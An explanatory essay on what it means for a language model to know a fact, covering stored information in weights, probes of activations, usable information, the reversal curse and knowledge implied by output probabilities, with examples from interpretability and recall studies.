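# What it means for a neural network to know something: stored correlations, implied probabilities and reportable answers

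## How a language model learns, computes and answers

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. Programmers don't write the weights by hand; a training procedure sets them through many small corrections. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions. These systems reproduce so many facts that people naturally talk about what they "know", but the word covers several different things. Researchers can sometimes recover a fact from a model that never states it, and a model can get a fact right when a question is worded one way and wrong when it is worded another. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of how a language model works.

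### One prompt, from input to answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model processes the sentence.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers in sequence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "is" come to include information about "Dallas" and "capital". Then a small network processes the numbers for each token separately. All these intermediate numbers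 are called activations. The model computes new activations for each prompt, while its weights stay the same after training.

Among the activations for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a pattern that stood for Texas, a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. To test whether the answer really ran through that pattern, they suppressed it and switched on the one they had found for California in a matching prompt about Oakland. The model now completed the sentence with "Sacramento". (Their tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Dallas is one of the successes.)

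Since the prompt never mentions Texas, the weights must have supplied it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes how such a step could work, with the basketball player Michael Jordan as the example. Much of what a layer does is to multiply its incoming activations by a grid of weights. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th incoming number and $w_i$ for the $i$-th row of the grid, and the output is

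$$y = \sum_i x_i\, w_i .$$

Suppose $x_1$ is large whenever the text concerns Michael Jordan. The layer then adds a large multiple of row $w_1$ to its output. If that row has a high value in the position that stands for basketball, the activations now represent basketball too. The input determines how much of the row is added, while the row itself holds the link to basketball. Beckmann presents this as an idealised case. Real networks spread a concept over many numbers, so the stored link is usually between patterns and seldom in a single weight.

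After the last layer the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into output probabilities, which add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

$T$ is a setting called temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities, and lower values shift probability towards the most probable token. Software outside the network then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

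A written answer is therefore often one draw among many possible ones. The probability of a whole answer $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, after a context $c$, is the product of the steps:

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the first of two tokens has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.2, the pair has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand will usually not appear in a thousand draws, but anyone with access to the probabilities can read that value directly. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model generally cannot report the value when asked.

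### How the weights get their values

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the procedure gives the model the beginning of a passage, compares its output probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts every weight to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across a large part of the public internet, without checking whether the passages are true.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model has 32 billion weights. The team first pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on a 100-billion-token mix that leaned towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

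Turning the result into an assistant took about nine more days. The team first trained the model to imitate good answers, then to favour the better of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever in the model produced high-scoring answers. Nearly all the text that such a model processes comes before this second phase, so presumably most of its facts do too. The second phase mainly changes what the model does with those facts.

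Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about a name that the model had no information on, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the same question in a chat format, with the same weights, the model replied with an apology and said it could find no definitive record of such a person. The researchers found a group of activations that promote "can't answer" replies. The chat format turns these on by default, and familiar names turn them off. When the researchers artificially raised the activations that go with familiar names, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Lowering those same activations for a question about Michael Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty, though it otherwise names his sport readily. The interventions had to be quite strong, which suggests that the researchers had found only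 part of the mechanism. Still, whether an assistant answers seems to depend partly on a mechanism separate from the one that produces the answer.

### Standing beliefs and passing judgements

Philosophers have long distinguished occurrent beliefs from dispositional ones, and the distinction fits language models rather well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently when it crosses his mind, which is seldom, and only dispositionally the rest of the time. In two brief asides in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be encoded in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and in the same way a link between Paris and France would remain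 in a model's weights when nobody is running it. Chalmers prefers the word "judgment" for the active state. Beckmann proposes the same mapping and leaves its careful exploration for later work.

The mapping is a good guide to where to look, but it doesn't settle what one has found there. A disposition must be able to show itself in some circumstances. In the encyclopedia's example, a runner is disposed to run a six-minute mile only if there are conditions under which she would do it. By that standard, a trace in the weights that no prompt could activate is stored information but not a dispositional belief. Activations raise a similar difficulty. An active pattern for Texas shows that the computation involves Texas somewhere, but Chalmers stresses that active concepts alone leave open which claim the system represents, and whether it represents that claim as true, as a goal or as a supposition.

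The terms "implicit" and "explicit" mark a different distinction, and writers use them in conflicting ways. Hongler and colleagues call knowledge explicit if a model reliably produces it as an answer, and implicit if an algorithm can work it out from the model's probabilities. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit" for everything that exists only in weights or activations, and "explicit" only for records outside the model that people can read and correct.

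### An invented novel and five questions

Imagine a novel called *The Drainage Commissioner*, by Hanneke Prowse, that sold a few hundred copies. Two reviews and some library catalogue entries mention it, and a language model was pretrained on all of them. Does the model know who wrote the book?

The first test is whether the fact is stored in the weights. This is the loosest test, because any trace that correlates with the author's name counts, whether or not the model can use it. Nobody can simply read such a trace off billions of numbers, so a tester might give the model the opening of a catalogue entry and see whether it continues with "Prowse". If it does, the name is almost certainly stored, but the tester learns little if it doesn't.

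To test whether the output probabilities imply that Prowse wrote the book, the tester asks the model who wrote it and compares the probabilities of Prowse and four other novelists. The result depends on the procedure and on how much computing it may use, which is why Hongler and colleagues define implicit knowledge relative to a fixed computing budget. A tester who was also allowed to try prompts that begin like a catalogue entry could get a different result from the same model.

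To test whether the activations rank the correct name first, the tester runs the question through the model with each of the five names attached, records the activations, and scores them with a probe, a small classifier trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), whose test facts include who wrote particular books, calls it hidden knowledge when such an internal ranking beats every ranking based on output probabilities.

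A probe may pick up something that plays no part in what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether the model uses an internal mark of truth when it works out its output. Following the method of the Dallas experiment, a researcher could find the activations that represent Prowse, replace them with those for another novelist, and see whether the model now shelves the book under a different letter.

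A model has explicit knowledge of a fact if it gives the right answer when asked, which is also the everyday test of knowing something. Testing this requires asking the question in several wordings and sampling several answers to each, because a single correct answer may be luck.

The table shows how one model could pass some of these tests and fail others. The model, the novel and the results are all invented.

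| Question | What the tester does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it stored in the weights? | Supplies the start of a catalogue entry | Pass: the model continues with "Prowse" |
| Do the output probabilities imply it? | Compares five names after the plain question | Fail: a famous novelist gets 0.30, Prowse 0.01 |
| Do the activations rank it first? | Applies a probe to the same five names | Pass: Prowse scores highest |
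| Does behaviour depend on it? | Swaps the activations for Prowse and asks for the shelf | Fail: the shelf stays the same |
| Does the model give it when asked? | Asks 20 times in several wordings | Fail: Prowse never comes up |

Other patterns are possible. If assistant training had made the model apologise whenever it was asked about an obscure person, it would fail the last test even if Prowse had the highest probability of the five names.

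An experiment with real models shows how much such results can depend on the form of the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented 30 facts about fictitious celebrities, so that they could control exactly what a model had seen, and trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on paraphrases of them. One was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When the training sentences put the description first, the largest version gave the name in reply to the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, as in the Barrington case, it never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one from the list. So if both reviews and every catalogue entry begin with "Hanneke Prowse", the question "Who wrote *The Drainage Commissioner*?" is harder for a model to answer than one that gives the name and asks for the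 book.

These failures call for different remedies. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that separating the two kinds of error helps reduce them. If a model lacks a fact, the remedy is more training text or a larger model. If it has the fact but answers wrongly, the remedy is to change the later training or let the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Where people cannot check the answers themselves, recovering what the model knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The second kind of failure is common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without intermediate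 reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as "encoded" after one success in a favourable context but as "known" only after success on four separate questions, two of them in reverse order. But the scoring was the same for famous and obscure subjects, and recall was much worse for the obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages.

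## Information stored in the weights and whether it can be got out

The simplest definition of knowledge is that a system knows a fact if its state carries information about that fact. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, makes this exact. It measures uncertainty, roughly, by the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask, on average, to find out how things stand. Suppose an object lies in one of eight equally likely places in a shipping container. Three well-chosen questions will locate it, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is 3 bits. In general, the entropy of an unknown $Y$ is

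$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

Now put a computer with a camera in the container and let it search. If its memory records the exact place, anyone who reads the memory has no questions left to ask. If the memory records only which half of the container the object is in, two questions remain. The mutual information between the memory $X$ and the location $Y$ is the drop in entropy that comes from reading the memory:

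$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

It is 3 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, whatever code the computer uses to record the location.

The formula uses probabilities, so nobody can compute it from a single snapshot of one computer and one object. To apply it to a language model and the invented novel *The Drainage Commissioner*, one has to imagine training the model many times, in worlds where different people wrote the book, and ask whether the final weights differ between those worlds. They almost certainly would, because pretraining adjusts the weights in response to every passage. By this definition, a model knows practically everything it was trained on, including details that no question could bring out.

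### The rock and the sunken map

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, met the same problem with physical objects. Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would let people tell what an AI system knows from its internals, without trusting its answers. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might want to switch it off if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology.

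Mutual information is too broad a measure of knowledge. The light that reaches the computer's camera also strikes the computer's case and disturbs a few electrons there, so the case also carries information about the object's location. A rock orbiting the Earth similarly picks up an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Everything also has complete information about itself, because substituting $X$ for $Y$ in the formula leaves no uncertainty and gives $I(X;X) = H(X)$. A rock's complete information about itself gives it no power over anything. A computer that used an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor would gain nothing by this measure, because its information about itself was already complete.

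Flint tried several replacements. One was resemblance between map and territory. This works for a paper chart of a coastline but fails for the same chart in computer memory, where it is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like a coast. Another was to count only information stored in digital states, such as those of a memory chip. That rules out the rock, but a machine that records everything would count as knowing more than a person who forgets the details and keeps a working model of what happened.

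A more promising attempt ties knowledge to action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint imagines freezing the world as a computer-driven go-kart enters a right turn, swapping the turn for a left one, and letting time run again. A kart that had been planning for the right turn now drives worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A kart that drives until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course does the same thing in both cases, even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor recordings. The drop in performance measures how much a kart's behaviour had come to depend on that particular track.

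Flint gives up this definition because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet it seems wrong to deny that it held knowledge. A reader commenting on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that, by the same reasoning, the go-kart's hard drive would hold knowledge, since someone could retrieve that too and find accurate recordings on it. The reader suggested that the two differ in how much computation it takes to get from each of them to a decision about where to steer.

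Other readers thought that Flint should have stayed with mutual information. One of them, duck_master, accepted all the counterexamples as real cases of knowledge. Anyone who examined the rock atom by atom for long enough could learn about human affairs from it, so at that level of detail it does contain the knowledge. Someone who could examine only its larger features would learn about its chemistry and fractures but nothing about people. Asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, duck_master replied that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent even if knowledge in general cannot. Another commenter on the series wanted to build on mutual information by adding a definition of accessibility. Information would count as accessible, relative to some goal, if gaining it made a system better at reaching that goal. This definition still requires an account of what a goal is.

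Mutual information does measure something real, as its defenders say, and Flint never denied that the rock carries information, but this doesn't answer his question about the vacuum cleaner. duck_master went on to define a narrower "actionable" knowledge, which requires a representation simple enough for an agent to act on easily. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes (scrambled fingerprints) of everything it observed would have plenty of information but no actionable knowledge. Flint doubted that simplicity was the main requirement, since notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are simpler than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics but much less useful. A third commenter, Chloe Thompson, proposed measuring how much a region shortens the shortest program that outputs the fact, then had second thoughts because a program's length doesn't measure the time and memory it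 takes to run.

### What a given reader can extract

A year before this exchange, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of information that accounts for limits on the reader's computing power. Its motivating example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing would reveal the plans, but they don't help an analyst who can't break the cipher.

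The remedy is to fix a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$ in advance. Each reader $f$ looks at $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible $y$. It then pays a penalty of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true answer: nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it said fifty-fifty, and more if it leaned the wrong way. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the average penalty of its best reader,

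$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the improvement over the best reader in the class that sees nothing at all ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If the class contains every possible reader, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. In Shannon's theory, processing $X$ cannot increase the information it carries about $Y$, but with a smaller class of readers, processing can increase the usable information: an analyst who got nothing from encrypted messages can read the plans once the messages are decrypted. Usable information also has a direction, which is why the notation has an arrow. A reader with limited time can multiply two large primes but cannot recover them from the product, because factoring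 is much harder than multiplying.

A fact can be out of reach for simple readers without any serious cryptography. Let $F$ be the answer to some yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and let $K$ be the result of an unrelated coin toss. A network stores $K$ and also $B = F \text{ XOR } K$, which is 1 when $F$ and $K$ differ and 0 when they match. Four cases are possible, all equally likely:

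| $K$ | $B$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either stored number alone, $K$ or $B$, leaves the two values of $F$ equally likely. Together they determine $F$, so the mutual information between the pair and $F$ is 1 bit.

Now take a linear reader, which computes a score $s = aK + bB + c$ and gives $F = 1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It needs high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the top and bottom rows. But the middle scores add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so do the other two, so both pairs have the same average, $m$. Because the penalty curves upwards, spreading the scores within a pair can only make things worse, and the reader's average penalty is at least

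$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log_2(1+e^{-m}) + \log_2(1+e^{m})\right] \;\ge\; 1.$$

Equality holds at $m = 0$. This reader can do no better than always give each answer probability 1/2, as it would without any input, so the usable information is 0 bits.

A linear reader can extract the whole bit if it also receives the product $KB$, because $F = K + B - 2KB$. The result also depends on what counts as "linear". A reader that only checks whether $K + B$ is at least 1, and then reports the correct odds for each outcome, gets about 0.31 bits. Most probes are simple readers of roughly this sort, so failing to find a fact with a probe doesn't show that the fact is absent. A developer who removed from a model only what a linear reader could find might leave the fact fully recoverable.

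Measuring usable information requires choosing a particular thing to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure for a whole body of data: how much structure an observer with limited computing can learn from it, excluding randomness. Animal photographs with their pixels shuffled, for example, have high entropy but almost no structure to learn. This measure is closer to Flint's concern about the difference between a recording and a textbook, but it doesn't settle whether a model has any particular fact.

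### A hundred thousand invented people

The most important reader of a language model's stored information is usually a person typing a question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how much of that information such a person can get. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew every detail at random except the city of work, which was determined by the employer. This makes the information unusually easy to measure. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and a model can't work it out from anything else.

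They then trained a small model from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. Given a biography up to the point where a fact was due, the model predicted the first token of that fact over 99% of the time. Next, they trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, and tested it on the other half. It got 9.7% right. It did much better on birth dates (33%), which always came immediately after the name, than on the other facts. Neither a model more than five times as large nor 1,350 passes through the biographies solved the problem.

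What did help was changing the biographies:

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, each in a random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li applied probes to the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one fixed version, the probes identified the employer with only 2% accuracy just after the person's name, and could read it only at the word before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, and hardly at all to the person. A question that gives only the person's name therefore leaves out most of the cue. In the model trained on five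 reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could read all six facts almost as soon as the name had appeared.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. So the rest of the training data can affect whether a model stores a sentence in a form it can use to answer questions. Adding varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else.

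These models were tiny and trained on artificial data, but according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier work had established that small models trained on this dataset store and use knowledge much as large ones do. Real training data often repeats facts in different words, at least for well-known subjects, which may be why present-day models aren't sensitive to wording in the same way. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stuck closely to the text of Wikipedia with natural rephrasings of them and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. However, deliberately rewording the training text doesn't ensure that a model can recall every fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a model with 70 billion weights that still recalled only 62.7% of the facts after extra pretraining on Wikipedia-style documents, with sophisticated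 rewriting of the text.

### Facts learned in one direction

Rewording a fact in the training data doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if every version puts its two halves in the same order. Berglund and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington. They gave the model thirty paraphrases of each fact and added other facts in both orders, hoping it would pick up the pattern. A model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse.

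Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on facts about real people. It could name the parents of famous people 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33%, although they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Meta's Llama models, which had had no assistant training, showed a gap in the same direction.

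The same models have no trouble inferring "B is A" when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the difficulty lies in what training leaves in the weights rather than in ordinary logic. Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation: a training step on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the mother's name more probable after the son's, but doesn't reward the model for producing his name from hers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B often gives a sentence that doesn't follow, so not every swap should count as a reversal. "Hanneke Prowse is a novelist" is no reason to answer "Hanneke Prowse" when someone asks for the name of a novelist.

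Someone could have got the information that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise out of GPT-4's weights by going down a list of celebrities, such as the 1,000 that Berglund and colleagues started from, and asking for each person's mother until the answer was Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This method takes up to a thousand questions in the easy direction, from child to parent, to answer one question in the hard direction, from parent to child. It is rather like finding the factors of a large number by multiplying candidates.

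Developers have since found ways to reduce the problem in training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued that even trillions of tokens wouldn't remove it, since most facts are rare. They got large improvements by also training models on reversed text, with the names left intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversals from almost zero to 50%.

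The reversal curse is now only moderate in the large commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions about facts it had stored when they were asked in the original direction, and 74% in reverse. When it could write out intermediate reasoning first, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models was clearly worse in the reverse direction, and nine were better.

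Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice result to mean that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That may be right, but the model could instead be starting from each name the question supplies and checking it in the direction it learned. This is the celebrity-list method with four names instead of a thousand. Intermediate reasoning could work in a similar way, if the model comes up with some likely names and then tests them. The model can reach the answer under either explanation, but only the first requires a stored link from the description to the name.

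Reasoning also helps models recall facts unrelated to reversal. In models built for reasoning, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of those that it didn't seem to have stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning lets models answer simple one-step questions that they could otherwise almost never answer. But a model that makes up a related fact while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do it better.

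Facts stored in a larger model aren't necessarily easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found no trace of 85% of the facts they tested in the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, compared with 23% in the 27-billion-weight version. Over the same range of sizes, the share of facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning rose as high as 40%.

Testers who help a model answer must track how much of the answer they supply. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only the first token of the answer and asks it to produce the rest. The correct first token might help just by ruling out most of the alternatives, so the test compares it with the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability.

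Saying that a fact is "in the weights" is incomplete without specifying who is trying to extract it and with what resources. The relevant person depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for facts should consider an ordinary user who asks once and reads the reply. But making sure that a model can't reveal the recipe for a nerve agent requires considering the most patient and best-equipped person who might obtain the weights.

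## Answers implied by the model's probabilities

Someone who can see a language model's output probabilities can work out things that nobody could learn by typing questions. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) distinguished explicit from implicit knowledge, a distinction that Hongler and colleagues later adopted. The fact that an ant has six legs is explicit knowledge if it appears in most of a chatbot's sampled replies to a question about ants. Implicit knowledge is much broader, and this first definition included every answer that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities, with no limit on computing time.

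One of Hongler and Emil's examples concerns a model's loss on a sentence, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that sentence. Suppose a model gives the four words of "what is your name" probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The product is 0.0001, so the loss is −ln(0.0001), or about 9.2. The model can't state this number, even if it can explain what its loss on the sentence means and write the code to compute it.

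In another example, a prompt repeats the word "Elephant" and then asks what the model would say if it were asked to name five random animals without any of the preceding text. The right answer is the model's usual mix of animals, but the repeated word affects what it says. Someone with access to the probabilities can find the right answer by running the model without the repeated word.

Hongler and Emil hold that a chatbot's explicit knowledge is always part of its implicit knowledge, because sampling is itself an algorithm that uses the model's probabilities. But they describe a game in which some implicit knowledge can't be explicit. White writes a text of 1,000 tokens. Black then writes 50 tokens meant to make White's text as predictable as possible to a scoring model, and White earns points for how unpredictable the text remains. The scoring model's probabilities determine the best text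 for White. But suppose White is the same model and reliably produces this text after reading the rules, which take fewer than 50 tokens. Black could then submit the rules, and White's text would become highly predictable. So the model can't reliably give the answer that its own probabilities determine.

### Perfect chess and other unwanted knowledge

This definition credits models with far too much knowledge. For example, it can be extremely hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a colouring is easy. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible colourings. An algorithm could in principle go through them all and use the model to check each one, so by this definition a model that can check a colouring has implicit knowledge of a solution for every network that has one. Similarly, a model that can tell legal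 chess moves from illegal ones has implicit knowledge of perfect play, because an algorithm could use it to explore every possible game. Hongler and Emil accept both conclusions.

Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. Formal theories of knowledge usually imply that people know everything that follows from what they know, so anyone who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses an example from Robert Stalnaker. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could quickly give the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether someone who can only confirm the product knows the factors.

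### Setting a computing budget

The fixed computing budget that Hongler and colleagues added a year later rules out perfect chess, which by Aaronson's rough figure would take 10<sup>60</sup> steps. But someone still has to choose the budget, and whether the model "knows" a solution then depends on that choice, which isn't a property of the model. With a budget of 60,000 checks, a brute-force search can try every colouring of a 10-point network, but not of a 20-point network, which has about 3.5 billion colourings.

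A limit on computation also does little to settle whether a model knows the answer to a single question, because a program that just prints "43 and 37" answers the factoring question with almost no computation and without consulting any model. Aaronson suggests defining knowledge as having an efficient method for answering a whole family of questions. But he points out that every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if treated as a question about large numbers in general, but easy for someone who notices that the number ends in 0.

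Even a general method for extracting answers from a model's probabilities may not use anything the model has learned. A good chess program could take the probabilities of a model that has never seen a chess game, ignore them and play well. Aaronson makes a similar point against philosophers who argue that a waterfall could count as playing chess if someone labelled its states in the right way. The waterfall would contribute nothing, because working out the labels would mean solving the chess problem. Aaronson proposes allowing only translation methods that are too weak to solve the problem by themselves. With language models, a tester could run the same method on a second model that never saw the relevant facts, and credit the first model only with how much better it does than the second. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information includes this kind of comparison, because it subtracts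 what the best reader could do with no input.

So the budget removes the most absurd cases, but the tester must still choose its size, the family of questions and the algorithms allowed. That may be acceptable if the tester states these choices. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four approaches to the problem and treat the choice among them as practical. In one of the four, an agent knows a statement if her own algorithm returns "Yes" for that statement. Hongler and colleagues allow the algorithm to belong to an outside investigator, which makes it less natural to say that the model itself knows the statement.

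Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, measured how much such an algorithm can add. Their algorithm has a model write a solution, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one. It repeats this many times, with no further training or outside check on the answers.

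The search favours texts that are probable as a whole, which differs from choosing probable tokens one at a time. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. If planning always leads to the same text, and guessing leads to one of three texts with an overall probability of 0.2 each, the planned text is the most probable of the four. Karan and Du's algorithm is designed to sample texts in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which would select the planned text about 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the corresponding amount sharpens each choice of token separately, so the model would plan only about 16% of the time.

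Karan and Du tested a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math, on 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% |
| Search using the model's own probabilities | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on similar problems | 78.5% |

The search generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computing, provided most of the same advantage. That part of the gap reflects how the software picks tokens more than knowledge that requires a search to recover. The results also depend on the search method. According to *Scalable Power Sampling*, two methods that would agree given unlimited computing can behave quite differently when computing is limited. If one algorithm fails to find an answer, another might still find it with the same amount of computing.

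### Where written reasoning belongs

Hongler and Emil say that when a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, the answer could count as either explicit or implicit knowledge. It is explicit because the model eventually states it, but one can also see the reasoning as an algorithm that extracts something implicit.

Reasoning helps partly by giving the model more steps in which to compute. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Real reasoning helped more, and the researchers recovered most of the benefit when they switched reasoning off and gave the model, in the prompt, the related facts it had recalled while reasoning.

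Since the model does all this itself in response to a question, it seems simplest to count the answer as explicit knowledge and state how much reasoning the model was allowed. But reasoning makes implicit knowledge harder to measure. The probability that a model will end up giving answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every piece of reasoning $r$ it might write first:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r).$$

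Nobody can add up all the terms, so a tester has to estimate the total by sampling. The probability of the answer immediately after the question is easy to read off, but it applies only when the model answers without thinking first.

### An answer by Bayes' theorem

Probabilities can also imply an answer that the model never gives. Imagine that a model's probabilities put the chance that a certain well is contaminated ($C$) at 0.02. They put the chance that a test strip turns blue ($E$) at 0.9 if the well is contaminated and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of contamination given a blue strip is

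$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 0.155.$$

Among 1,000 such wells, 18 contaminated ones and 98 clean ones would turn the strip blue, so the three probabilities imply a 15.5% chance that a well with a blue strip is contaminated. If someone asks the model directly for this chance, it might still answer 90%, a mistake that people often make too.

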